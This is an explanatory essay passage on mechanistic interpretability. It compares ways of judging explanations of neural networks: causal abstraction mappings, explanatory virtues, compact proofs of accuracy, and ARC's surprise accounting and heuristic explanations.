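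5. Among the descriptions that pass, we should therefore choose the one that does best on these features.

### A true mapping that explains little

Geiger and colleagues, who distinguish implementing from explaining in this way, accept a mapping as enough for implementation because it gives control over the network. They think we would have little reason to want more if we cared only about one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, in one network at one moment.

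In their rival circuit for the pairs task, D2 works out the whole answer and D1 is idle. This circuit shows why we usually ask for more. Recoding it gives the three-gate algorithm's variables as follows.

| First pair | Second pair | D1, used as B1 | D2, the answer | B2 (1 if D1 = D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches | Differs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Differs | Matches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
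| Differs | Differs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B2 is correct in every row, but to intervene on it we have to add a connection from D1 to D2, which the circuit lacks. We set B2 to 1 by making D2 copy D1, and to 0 by making D2 the opposite of D1. (For B1, the replacements that Geiger and colleagues print for the value 0 are the ones for 1.) Simple changes to the circuit also look odd in the algorithm's terms. Flipping D1 alone has no effect on the output, but after recoding it counts as flipping both B1 and B2, and the two changes cancel.

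If new objects, such as arrows, enter the circuit as zeros and ones, both descriptions predict the right answers on new pairs. To tell which description explains that success, we need an object with a new code. On inputs of 0 and 1, D2 is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even, so it could get its answers by adding the four inputs and checking whether the total is even, without comparing anything.

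Suppose it works this way and we add a third object with the code 2. On (0,1,0,2) both pairs differ, so the right answer is yes, and the three-gate algorithm gives that answer if its gates test for equality. For D2, the total is 3, which is odd, so the answer is no. The recoding also fails. D1 and D2 are both 0, so B2 is 1, which should mean that the second pair matches, but 0 and 2 are different objects. If a network succeeds on inputs like this one, the three-gate algorithm explains the success and the even total doesn't. The results on the original 16 inputs are the same either way.

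Geiger and colleagues give three reasons why people almost always want more than a mapping. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know about the rest. They may also want to predict what the network will do after further training. And a task such as comparing relations is open-ended, so nobody can list all its instances or even say exactly what counts as one.

Further training can distinguish the two circuits even without new objects. Suppose we teach the network to count a smile and a frown as a match, using only examples whose first pair matches. If one component compares the second pair, and training changes that component, the new rule should carry over to examples whose first pair differs. If D2 handles all four inputs at once, the rule may not carry over.

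Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simple, general algorithm is the better guide to such cases because a system that has to learn a hard task from limited data will tend to find a compact solution, much as a person looking for an explanation does. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both favour solutions with short descriptions, and that some networks start to generalize at about the time an algorithm replaces memorized answers. The argument depends heavily on the empirical claim that such systems tend to find compact solutions, because without it a simple description might only be easier for us to remember.

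### When a less accurate description explains more

The best explanation may not be the description that fits best. Suppose a network for the pairs task works with ten faces, which gives 100 possible ordered pairs, and treats face 3 followed by face 7 as a match. An algorithm with an exception for that pair fits better than the three-gate algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues see reasons to prefer the three-gate algorithm anyway. It is simpler, and habitually choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions overall. Also, if the larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, the three-gate algorithm describes what the network is moving towards.

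But the exception could also be a clue. If faces 3 and 7 look alike, perhaps the network compares blurred versions of the faces, and a description that included the blur would predict this mistake and others like it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown because they can be characteristic of particular algorithms. So it makes sense to look for a pattern in the errors before dismissing them as noise.

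### Explanations inside the network

All this assumes that the network contains something for an explanation to get right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that it does. A network that generalizes has found regularities in its training data, and regularities allow compression. For example, we need only an equation and a starting position to reproduce the path of an ideal pendulum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard a network's learned computations as an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and they see the researcher's job as extracting it. They don't think compression is enough for understanding, since a zip file is compressed too. They also admit that some networks may have memorized answers or learned faulty rules of thumb, in which case the ur-explanation may not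 be very interesting.

They call a researcher's explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This is a stricter requirement than matching outputs, but the mapping problem remains because the comparison still needs an alignment map. A footnote refers to an argument that the ur-explanation is unique, which would help a great deal, but the published paper has only a pair of question marks in place of the cross-reference.

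Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the prompts, tools or sampling method around it.
- Ontic: it refers to real entities in the network, not to useful fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. A correlation, like the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, doesn't qualify.
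- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

It is hard to say whether the recoded three-gate algorithm is ontic. B2 doesn't correspond to any component of the rival circuit, but a rotated direction in a trained network doesn't correspond to a single neuron either, and most researchers accept such directions. The four conditions also allow explanations that nobody wants, such as a complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input.

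### The explanatory virtues

Some other standard has to separate good explanations from merely valid ones. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start with a case where two teams, one led by Bilal Chughtai and the other by Dashiell Stander, explained the same model by contradictory mechanisms, and both explanations seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose to settle such cases by explanatory virtues, which they define as features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these virtues from Bayesian statistics and from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and Carl Hempel.

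| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The observed data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Precision | The explanation makes narrow, risky predictions |
| Prior | The explanation is probable given background theory |
| Descriptiveness | It accounts for each observation taken separately |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for observations together better than separately |
| Power and unification | The counterparts of the last two for data that the explanation leads us to expect |
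| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short statement or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when proposing it |
| Falsifiability | It makes testable predictions |
| Hardness to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It draws on general laws of neural networks |

Co-explanation is the logarithm of a ratio. Given the explanation, the numerator is the probability of all the data together, and the denominator is the product of the probabilities of each observation. Suppose a network confuses faces 3 and 7 in both the first pair and the second. One explanation is that a single component compares both pairs, and another is that each pair has its own component. If both explanations give each confusion a 10% chance, the chance of seeing both confusions is 10% with a shared component, because they occur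 together, but only 1% with separate, independent components.

An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the value of

log P(data | E) − complexity(E)

Deutsch's example is the seasons. In one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace the goddess or the reason for her sadness without changing the weather the myth predicts. We can't swap out the details of the explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis in this way, and it correctly predicts that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter.

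Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary as the most important criteria for choosing between valid explanations. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is perfectly accurate but fails all three. It compresses nothing, predicts nothing new, and is easy to vary, since changing one weight slightly usually makes no difference to the network's performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge research on circuits to be strong on accuracy and falsifiability but weak on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give no credit to explanations that reuse the same parts for several tasks.

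### Two descriptions of one circuit

The rival circuit, in which D2 checks whether the total is even, is a good test of the virtues because we know how it works. One description is the recoded three-gate algorithm. In the other, which describes the circuit directly, D1 compares the first pair, but the result has no effect, and D2 checks the total.

| | Three gates | Direct description |
|---|---|---|
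| Accuracy on the 16 inputs | Perfect | Perfect |
| Falsifiable | Yes | Yes |
| Internal variables | 2 | 2 |
| Length in two-input XNOR gates | 3 | 4 |
| Length in checks for an even total | 3 | 2 |
| Hard to vary, judged by answers alone | Yes | No, because D1 could do anything |
| Prediction for (0,1,0,2) | Yes | No |

The descriptions tie on accuracy, falsifiability and number of variables, but the two measures of length rank them in opposite orders. The direct description needs one gate for D1 and three for D2. If we write everything as checks for an even total, the direct description needs one check for each, while the three-gate algorithm needs three.

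The three-gate algorithm is harder to vary, which is awkward because the direct description is the one that reports what the circuit's components do. D1 is idle, so an accurate description that mentions it contains a detail we can change without affecting any answer. This result depends on what we count as data. If we also want to explain D1's recorded values, we can no longer change what the description says D1 does. If we include the effects of flipping single components, the direct description explains them more simply, and we might reasonably count the recoding as part of the three-gate algorithm's complexity too.

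The circuit outputs "no" on (0,1,0,2), so the direct description is more fruitful, but we can learn this only by running the circuit on that input. Fruitfulness is the probability a description gives to later data, so we cannot assess this virtue, one of the three most important, until somebody collects those data. Before then, we can judge only how much a description predicts.

### Weighing the virtues

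If one description is more accurate and another is simpler, choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Weighing such qualities badly can lead to serious mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an analysis by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who found that conspiracy theories are unusually good at co-explanation, which means tying together odd facts that the official account leaves unexplained. These theories are poor explanations mainly because they need so many extra assumptions, such as reasons why the cover-up hasn't come to light. Someone who gave enough weight to co-explanation would accept them.

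We can rule out some descriptions without deciding how much each virtue matters. If one description is at least as good as another on every virtue and better on at least one, we can drop the other. Choosing among the remaining descriptions means trading one virtue against another, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi would make that choice based on the researcher's purpose. For example, a crude intervention may need only a rough description, while a safety guarantee needs a precise one.

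*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a stricter version of this reply, in which researchers first fix the questions that the explanation has to answer, the candidates they will consider and the measure of error. Which candidate has the smallest error is then a fact about the network. Researchers apply virtues when they restrict the candidates or give some of them a higher prior probability. A researcher can still choose a list of candidates that makes a favourite win, but anyone who reads the list can see that it was an assumption. If some candidate answers every question exactly, asking fewer questions doesn't help to single out a winner, because it can add exact candidates but can't eliminate any.

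Two descriptions may tie even when people agree on how much weight to give each explanatory virtue. Suppose a network has two identical pathways, either of which is enough for the task. A description of one is exactly as simple, accurate and general as a description of the other, and the two also tie on any other virtue that doesn't depend on which pathway is described. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting both, which seems right because any choice between them would be arbitrary.

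### Simplicity and the choice of language

The reversal between gates and even totals isn't limited to small circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to a background theory, and a different theory may make different things easy to state. They also call counting entities slippery, because a very complicated entity counts the same as a very simple one.

When explanations are written as computer programs, a standard theorem limits how much the choice of programming language matters. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, whatever the program does. But that amount can easily be larger than the difference in length between two algorithms with three or four steps.

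Practical problems sometimes show that one measure of simplicity is better than another. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers usually judge their simplicity by how many features are active at once. Adding ever more specialized features to the dictionary can lower that count. Measuring description length instead removes much of the incentive to do this, because picking a feature from a larger dictionary takes more information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this change gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

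Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction in complex systems, offers a definition that does not depend on a choice of vocabulary. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) explains that the theory groups a system's pasts by the predictions they lead to about its future. These groups are the states of a canonical model, the smallest one that predicts as well as possible.

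Suppose the four inputs of the pairs task arrive one at a time and at random, and we want to predict the answer. We only need to remember whether the number of ones so far is even. After three inputs, the three-gate algorithm has to keep both the result for the first pair and the third object, so the canonical model is the one that tracks whether the total is even. This shows that the even total is the simpler description, but only for inputs of 0 and 1. We would get the same canonical model for a network that really does compare objects, and using it would lead us to make wrong predictions about the object coded 2.

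A more promising reply is that the relevant language is the network's own. If training favours solutions that are compact in terms of what the network can easily compute, researchers should measure simplicity in those terms. This fits the reason Geiger and colleagues give for trusting simple algorithms, but it requires knowing what a given architecture can easily compute. The network's concepts may also be hard for people to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand everything important in such networks, and offer no argument for it.

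### When the right candidate is missing

The best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. Philosophers call this the problem of the bad lot. It happened with the Othello network, whose board seemed to be stored in a non-linear form until researchers tried describing each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

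One safeguard is to report how often the best candidate is wrong, as well as how it compares with its rivals. If even the best candidate answers many questions wrongly, the list of candidates is poor. A low error is less informative, because a false description can also fit well, as Sutter and colleagues' parasite features do. Ordinary sentences are enough to refute the description in which gender controls the verb, since a competent model still writes "the woman is". For a variable whose predicted answers are all correct, such as the carry in addition, we would need other evidence.

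Another safeguard is to treat the winner as a hypothesis to test instead of concluding at once that it is true. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, turn this into a procedure with a preliminary principle and five more, which researchers can go through repeatedly:

- Ask how far a finding depends on the method of measurement.
- Treat the choice of neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis.
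- Separate the information a component contains from the information the network uses.
- Separate the fact that a component matters from the role it plays.
- Work out how the roles depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same under other conditions, and then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

In the rival circuit, D1 contains information about the first pair that the circuit never uses. Changing D2 changes the answer, but that doesn't show whether D2 compares objects or adds them up. To find out, we need an experiment where the two roles would give different answers, such as one using the object coded 2.

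Hu and colleagues draw many of their examples from neuroscience, where a single intervention has often misled researchers. Silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, which suggests that the region is essential. But the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted the singing by disturbing downstream circuits. Language models can also compensate for missing components, so deleting a component may show as much about the rest of the network as about the component itself.

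A 2016 study of mice by Nuo Li's group shows how a second intervention can help researchers choose between explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, each might serve as a backup for the other, or the two sides might depend on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. The explanation that fits both results combines two of these possibilities. Either side can keep the activity going, and the connection between them lets one restore the other.

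## Measuring explanations by proof length and surprise

People who agree on a list of explanatory virtues can still disagree about how much each one matters. A numerical measure would leave less room for disagreement. The main attempts to define one all start from the idea that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to establish how well it performs without running it on every input.

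The pairs task shows why this might help. Ten faces give 100 ordered pairs, and each input contains two pairs, so there are 10,000 inputs. Suppose one component of a network compares the first pair, another compares the second, and the output depends only on the two results. We can check each comparison on its 100 pairs and the last step on its four combinations. After these 204 checks, we know the network is right on all 10,000 inputs. In the rival circuit, where D2 works out the whole answer, we have to run D2 on all 10,000 inputs to confirm that the recoded B2 tracks the second pair, unless D2 has some other structure we can use. The three-gate algorithm can be mapped onto both circuits, but it reduces the number of checks only for the first.

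### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to a small transformer. They trained it 151 times, from different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The trained networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all work in much the same way. Attention gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of 1, so the largest number gets most of the weight, and the network then copies that number to its output.

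To turn this account into a proof, they wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. A separate mathematical argument shows that the result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The proof consists of this argument and the record of the program's run. A proof is better if it is shorter, measured in arithmetic operations, and if its bound is closer to the true accuracy. If the account of the network is wrong, the bound may be far below the true accuracy or the proof may be long, but the bound will still hold.

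The longest proof consists of running the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one uses the fact that a one-layer network of this type combines numbers by weighted averages. To show that the network handles (5, 9, 40, 12) correctly, this proof only has to check sequences with 40 as the maximum, 12 at the end and at most one other number, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12). Even shorter proofs also use the finding that the network's attention to a number depends almost entirely on the number's size.

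| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

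The last column roughly measures ignorance. It counts the free parameters that someone who accepts the proof's structural assumptions would still need in order to describe the network's behaviour fully. Proofs that leave fewer free parameters tend to be shorter.

The bounds also depend on how well an account fits a particular network. Some of the short proofs treat attention as varying in a single direction, the size of the number. This assumption is nearly true of every network, but it fits some better than others. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for the networks it fit better.

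The last two rows show a weakness of the measure, which is that the bound depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof as well as on the explanation. The two proofs are about the same length and leave the same amount unexplained, yet one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other because it handles sums better. If we minimize two terms separately, a variable that they share can take a different value in each, which makes the total look worse than it can ever be. Gross and colleagues found a way to reduce this error.

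### Three accounts of the same networks

Compact proofs have also helped with the dispute between Chughtai's and Stander's teams, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to motivate their explanatory virtues. The dispute is about networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, and multiplying two of them means doing one shuffle after the other. The result is always one of the same 120 shuffles, and the network has to identify it.

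Chughtai's team argued that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and selects the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. Stander's team argued that each neuron tests for a broad class of results. One neuron might test whether the two shuffles together move the second object to the fourth place. If they don't, the neuron raises the score of every shuffle that also doesn't move the second object there. With enough of these neurons, the right answer gets the highest score.

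In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another. In a typical case, the set is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each shuffle of the five objects shuffles the points in the same way. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons.

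They proved that a neuron's input weights follow this pattern if and only if the weights have both the property that Chughtai's team observed and the one that Stander's team observed. The earlier observations were therefore compatible, but they didn't include a precise account of how the neurons together produce the answer. The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. The smallest set of points has five members for the more common kind and ten for the other, so their circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

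To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs in four steps:

1. Use the account to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized network.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

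Under the new account, the idealized network's scores depend only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, not on which two shuffles it is given, so a single run is enough to check all 14,400 inputs.

They trained 100 networks and obtained these average bounds:

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| The account by Stander's team | 0% |
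| The new account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| The new account, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% |

The proofs from the new account took 0.75 seconds on average, while running the network on every input took 2.20 seconds. The earlier account by Chughtai's team left a central step of the multiplication unexplained, and Wu and colleagues got no useful bound from it.

The average of 50.4% combines bounds near 100% for about half the networks with bounds of zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with zero bounds really did work differently. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The researchers might not have noticed this without the proofs, because all 100 networks have both properties that the earlier teams described.

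Interventions had been less informative. Stander's team had run a series of them, and the results fitted its account. When Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, the results also fitted the account.

The zero for the account by Stander's team is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone has to translate an informal account into a proof, and here a rival team, Wu and colleagues, did so. They acknowledge that their translation may have made more worst-case assumptions than necessary, and treat a poor bound as only weak evidence against an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for evaluating any explanation that follows causes from input to output, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. But an account that is right about every neuron but vague about how they combine can get the same zero as one that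 is wrong about everything.

### From proofs to heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical methods for verifying the behaviour of AI systems, funded the project by Gross and colleagues but concluded that proofs would not work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* says this is because a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

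Gross and colleagues had encountered this problem even in their small transformer. A product of several matrices determines its attention. Simplifying each matrix separately introduced only small errors, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination of them. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

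Mathematicians have a similar difficulty with the digits of π. Almost everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, because no known pattern favours one digit over another. But nobody has proved it, because a proof would have to rule out every such pattern.

ARC therefore proposed heuristic explanations. In a heuristic explanation, we estimate a network's behaviour from the structure pointed out so far, presume there is no other, and revise the estimate if someone points out more. Suppose a neuron that detects curves in images gets strong input from an earlier curve detector. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, we would have to show that no other neuron cancels this input. In a heuristic explanation, we presume that none does until someone finds one that does. ARC notes that interpretability researchers already reason like this informally.

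ARC also made a heuristic estimate of the accuracy of the transformer that picks the largest number, and it was much closer to the true value than the proved bounds were. But the estimate comes with no guarantee and can be too high or too low if someone has overlooked a pattern, so we need another way to tell whether an explanation is good.

### Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

ARC's answer is to score an explanation by how surprising the behaviour remains once we have it, and to add the surprise of the explanation itself:

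total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about one fair coin toss carries one bit. An explanation's surprise measures, in bits, how unlikely it was that the network would turn out the way the explanation requires. The explanation's length and surprise correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but we can add them because both are in bits.

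ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves have the same layout and receive the same inputs. In each half, four gates feed two gates, which feed one. A final gate combines the two halves' outputs. Any wire entering a gate may have a NOT on it. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on every input we try.

With no explanation, we treat TRUE and FALSE as equally likely on each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so the chance of 256 TRUEs is one in 2²⁵⁶. That is 256 bits of surprise, one for each case that a brute-force proof would check.

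**The last gate is an OR.** An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four input combinations. Noticing that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total is about 107.25 bits.

**The NOTs follow a pattern.** Each wire into a gate in the top half has a corresponding wire in the bottom half. At the eight wires nearest the inputs, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT, so the two carry opposite values and their correlation is −1. At the later wires, and at the two wires into the last gate, either both have a NOT or neither does.

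The effect of the first gates depends on their types, which we still treat as random. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart an OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both have the same type, their outputs differ only half the time. On average, the correlation is therefore −0.5 after one layer, −0.25 after two and −0.125 at the last gate. The last gate's inputs are then slightly less likely to both be FALSE, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

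The pattern covers 15 pairs of wires and adds 15 bits to the explanation, bringing it to 16 bits. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits, so the explanation and surprise together total about 107.17 bits.

**The ANDs and ORs also follow a pattern.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this pattern for the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (p and q)" is the same as "(not p) or (not q)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One half must be TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

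| Structure pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Using the pattern in the NOTs adds almost as many bits as it saves, and it is worthwhile only once we have also noticed the pattern in the gates. A search for explanations that adds one pattern at a time and drops those that bring little improvement might well stop at 107 bits.

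ARC also suggests deciding when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If we picked circuits with this layout at random, about one in 2²³ would have all the patterns in the final explanation. ARC's researcher had chosen the top half of the circuit at random and built the bottom half as its negation. The explanation accounts for all of that selection, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

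In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, but it doesn't have to be. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, we probably can't do better than treating the output as random. A table of memorized answers can also be a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Finding a glider through two sensors

Researchers who want to find a concept inside a network usually train a map from the network's states to labels. In a 2022 thought experiment, ARC described an alternative, which is to look for the reason behind a correlation. The thought experiment is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

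Some scientists watch this world through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A sensor fires when its cell is alive. The scientists don't know the rules and can't see the grid. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

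They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Unknown to them, the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and simulates the game. The glider is now a latent object in the model, meaning it affects the readings without appearing in them. The scientists can't train a map to find it because they have no examples labelled "glider".

They can search for a heuristic explanation of the correlation. If they treat all cells as independent, they get the rate of 0.0001%, which leaves the correlation unexplained. A better explanation describes a sequence in which five particular cells come alive together, the pattern moves past A, nothing gets in its way, and it reaches B. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is still less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate expected from independent cells.

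They can also use the explanation as a detector. The next time A and B fire 100 steps apart, they check whether the events in the explanation took place inside the model. If the five cells appeared and nothing got in the way, a glider caused the readings. Otherwise, the cause was coincidence or something else.

A difficulty arises when several causes produce the same correlation. Gliders might account for 99.99% of it and another pattern, the acorn, for the remaining 0.01%. An explanation that includes both would give a detector for acorns as well as gliders. ARC suggests setting a threshold, such as 99.9% of the correlation, and counting a new case as a glider only if every explanation that reaches the threshold covers it. An explanation based on gliders alone reaches the threshold, so acorns are not counted as gliders.

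However, this rule can exclude too much. Any new case has some feature that was rare in the training data. An explanation restricted to cases without that feature still accounts for nearly all of the correlation but doesn't cover the new case, so we could reject every new case this way. Choosing the simplest explanation might prevent this, since the restriction is an extra clause, but ARC hoped to rule out such restrictions in another way.

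Even without the trick, the detector can reject real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that sends out one glider after another. The scientists' explanation covers only gliders that form by chance when the grid is first filled, so the detector rejects gliders from a gun. The scientists wanted to detect gliders, but their detector flags anything out of the ordinary. ARC considered defining the glider as the latest common cause of both sensors' readings, which would leave out how the glider formed, but was not sure this would work.

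Even if the scientists look for reasons, they still have to choose between descriptions. They have to decide how much of the correlation an explanation must cover and how much of the causal history belongs to the object.

### Minimum description length

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, an older method for choosing between models of data. Under this principle, we add the length of the model's description to the length of the data's description given the model, and choose the model with the smallest total. A more complicated model is better only if it shortens the data's description by more than it lengthens the model's description.

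In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the same basic idea motivates both, but they have different uses. Minimum description length selects a model for a dataset, whereas surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of a model we already have.

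Hilton illustrated this with the Boolean circuit. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, the shortest description is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit predicts the behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit never outputs FALSE.

The two methods agree more closely if we treat the circuit's gates as the data. The circuit has 15 gates, each either AND or OR, and 30 wires, each with or without a NOT, so it takes 45 bits to write down. Once we know the patterns, we need only 22 bits to specify the top half and whether the last two wires have NOTs, plus the length of the rule. The 23 bits saved equal the surprise in the final explanation.

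### What the bits depend on

A bit count always depends on the set of alternatives we considered possible beforehand, which ARC calls a reference class. Another reader asked why the last OR adds only 1 bit. Hilton answered that this comes from a "somewhat arbitrary" choice to consider only AND and OR gates, with equal probability. If XOR and XNOR gates were also possible, and all four types were equally likely, the last OR would add 2 bits and so would each of the seven pairs of gates, making the final explanation 31 bits instead of 23.

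That change would not affect the conclusion, because 31 bits is still far below 107. But the explanation with the pattern in the NOTs beats the one with the last OR alone by only 0.08 bits, so adding a single bit for stating the pattern would reverse their order. The choice of language causes the same problem for simplicity, and Hilton wrote that the core issue was unresolved. Some heuristic explanations may need several reference classes at once, or ones that don't correspond to any exact probabilities.

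Trained networks add another difficulty because their weights were selected by optimization rather than at random. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, applies surprise accounting to networks with fewer than 1,500 weights. It defines full understanding as an explanation with no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimization used to select the network. But we usually know only an upper limit on the optimization, which is the number of bits needed to store the weights.

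The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights. It takes two numbers and outputs which is smaller, with about one error in 13,000. In ARC's explanation, checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of some of them accounts for 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients add 4 bits, and two near-equalities between coefficients, each accurate to about one part in 2,048, add 22. ARC thinks the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal.

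ARC also believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. It doesn't understand one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Its researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons roughly compute and hand-built a larger network that does the task better. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, or use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

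### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC now pays less attention to surprise accounting and more to a practical contest with random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well for the same amount of computation. For a budget of N runs of the network, the condition on the error is:

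E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x M(c, x))²] ≤ (1/N) · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

Here M is the network, θ its weights and x a random input. G is the estimation method and π the explanation it uses, which may be about as long as the network. The left side is the method's average squared error, and the right side is the error we would expect from N random samples. The context c is a second, randomly chosen input that changes the question. Without c, the explanation could simply state the right answer, but no explanation of reasonable length could list the answers for every context.

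The method must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means the method can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of zero, but we test 100 inputs and get 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would stay close to zero, because it would count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as zero until someone found a reason to expect otherwise.

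This measure doesn't require us to choose a code, because error and computing time don't depend on how we count bits. Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand, but the measure gives no reason to prefer these over others that are equally useful for making estimates. ARC expects explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible.

The clearest success is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) with random weights. The method uses the weights to calculate how the mean, variance and other statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. ARC has since started a public contest to improve on the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according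 to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

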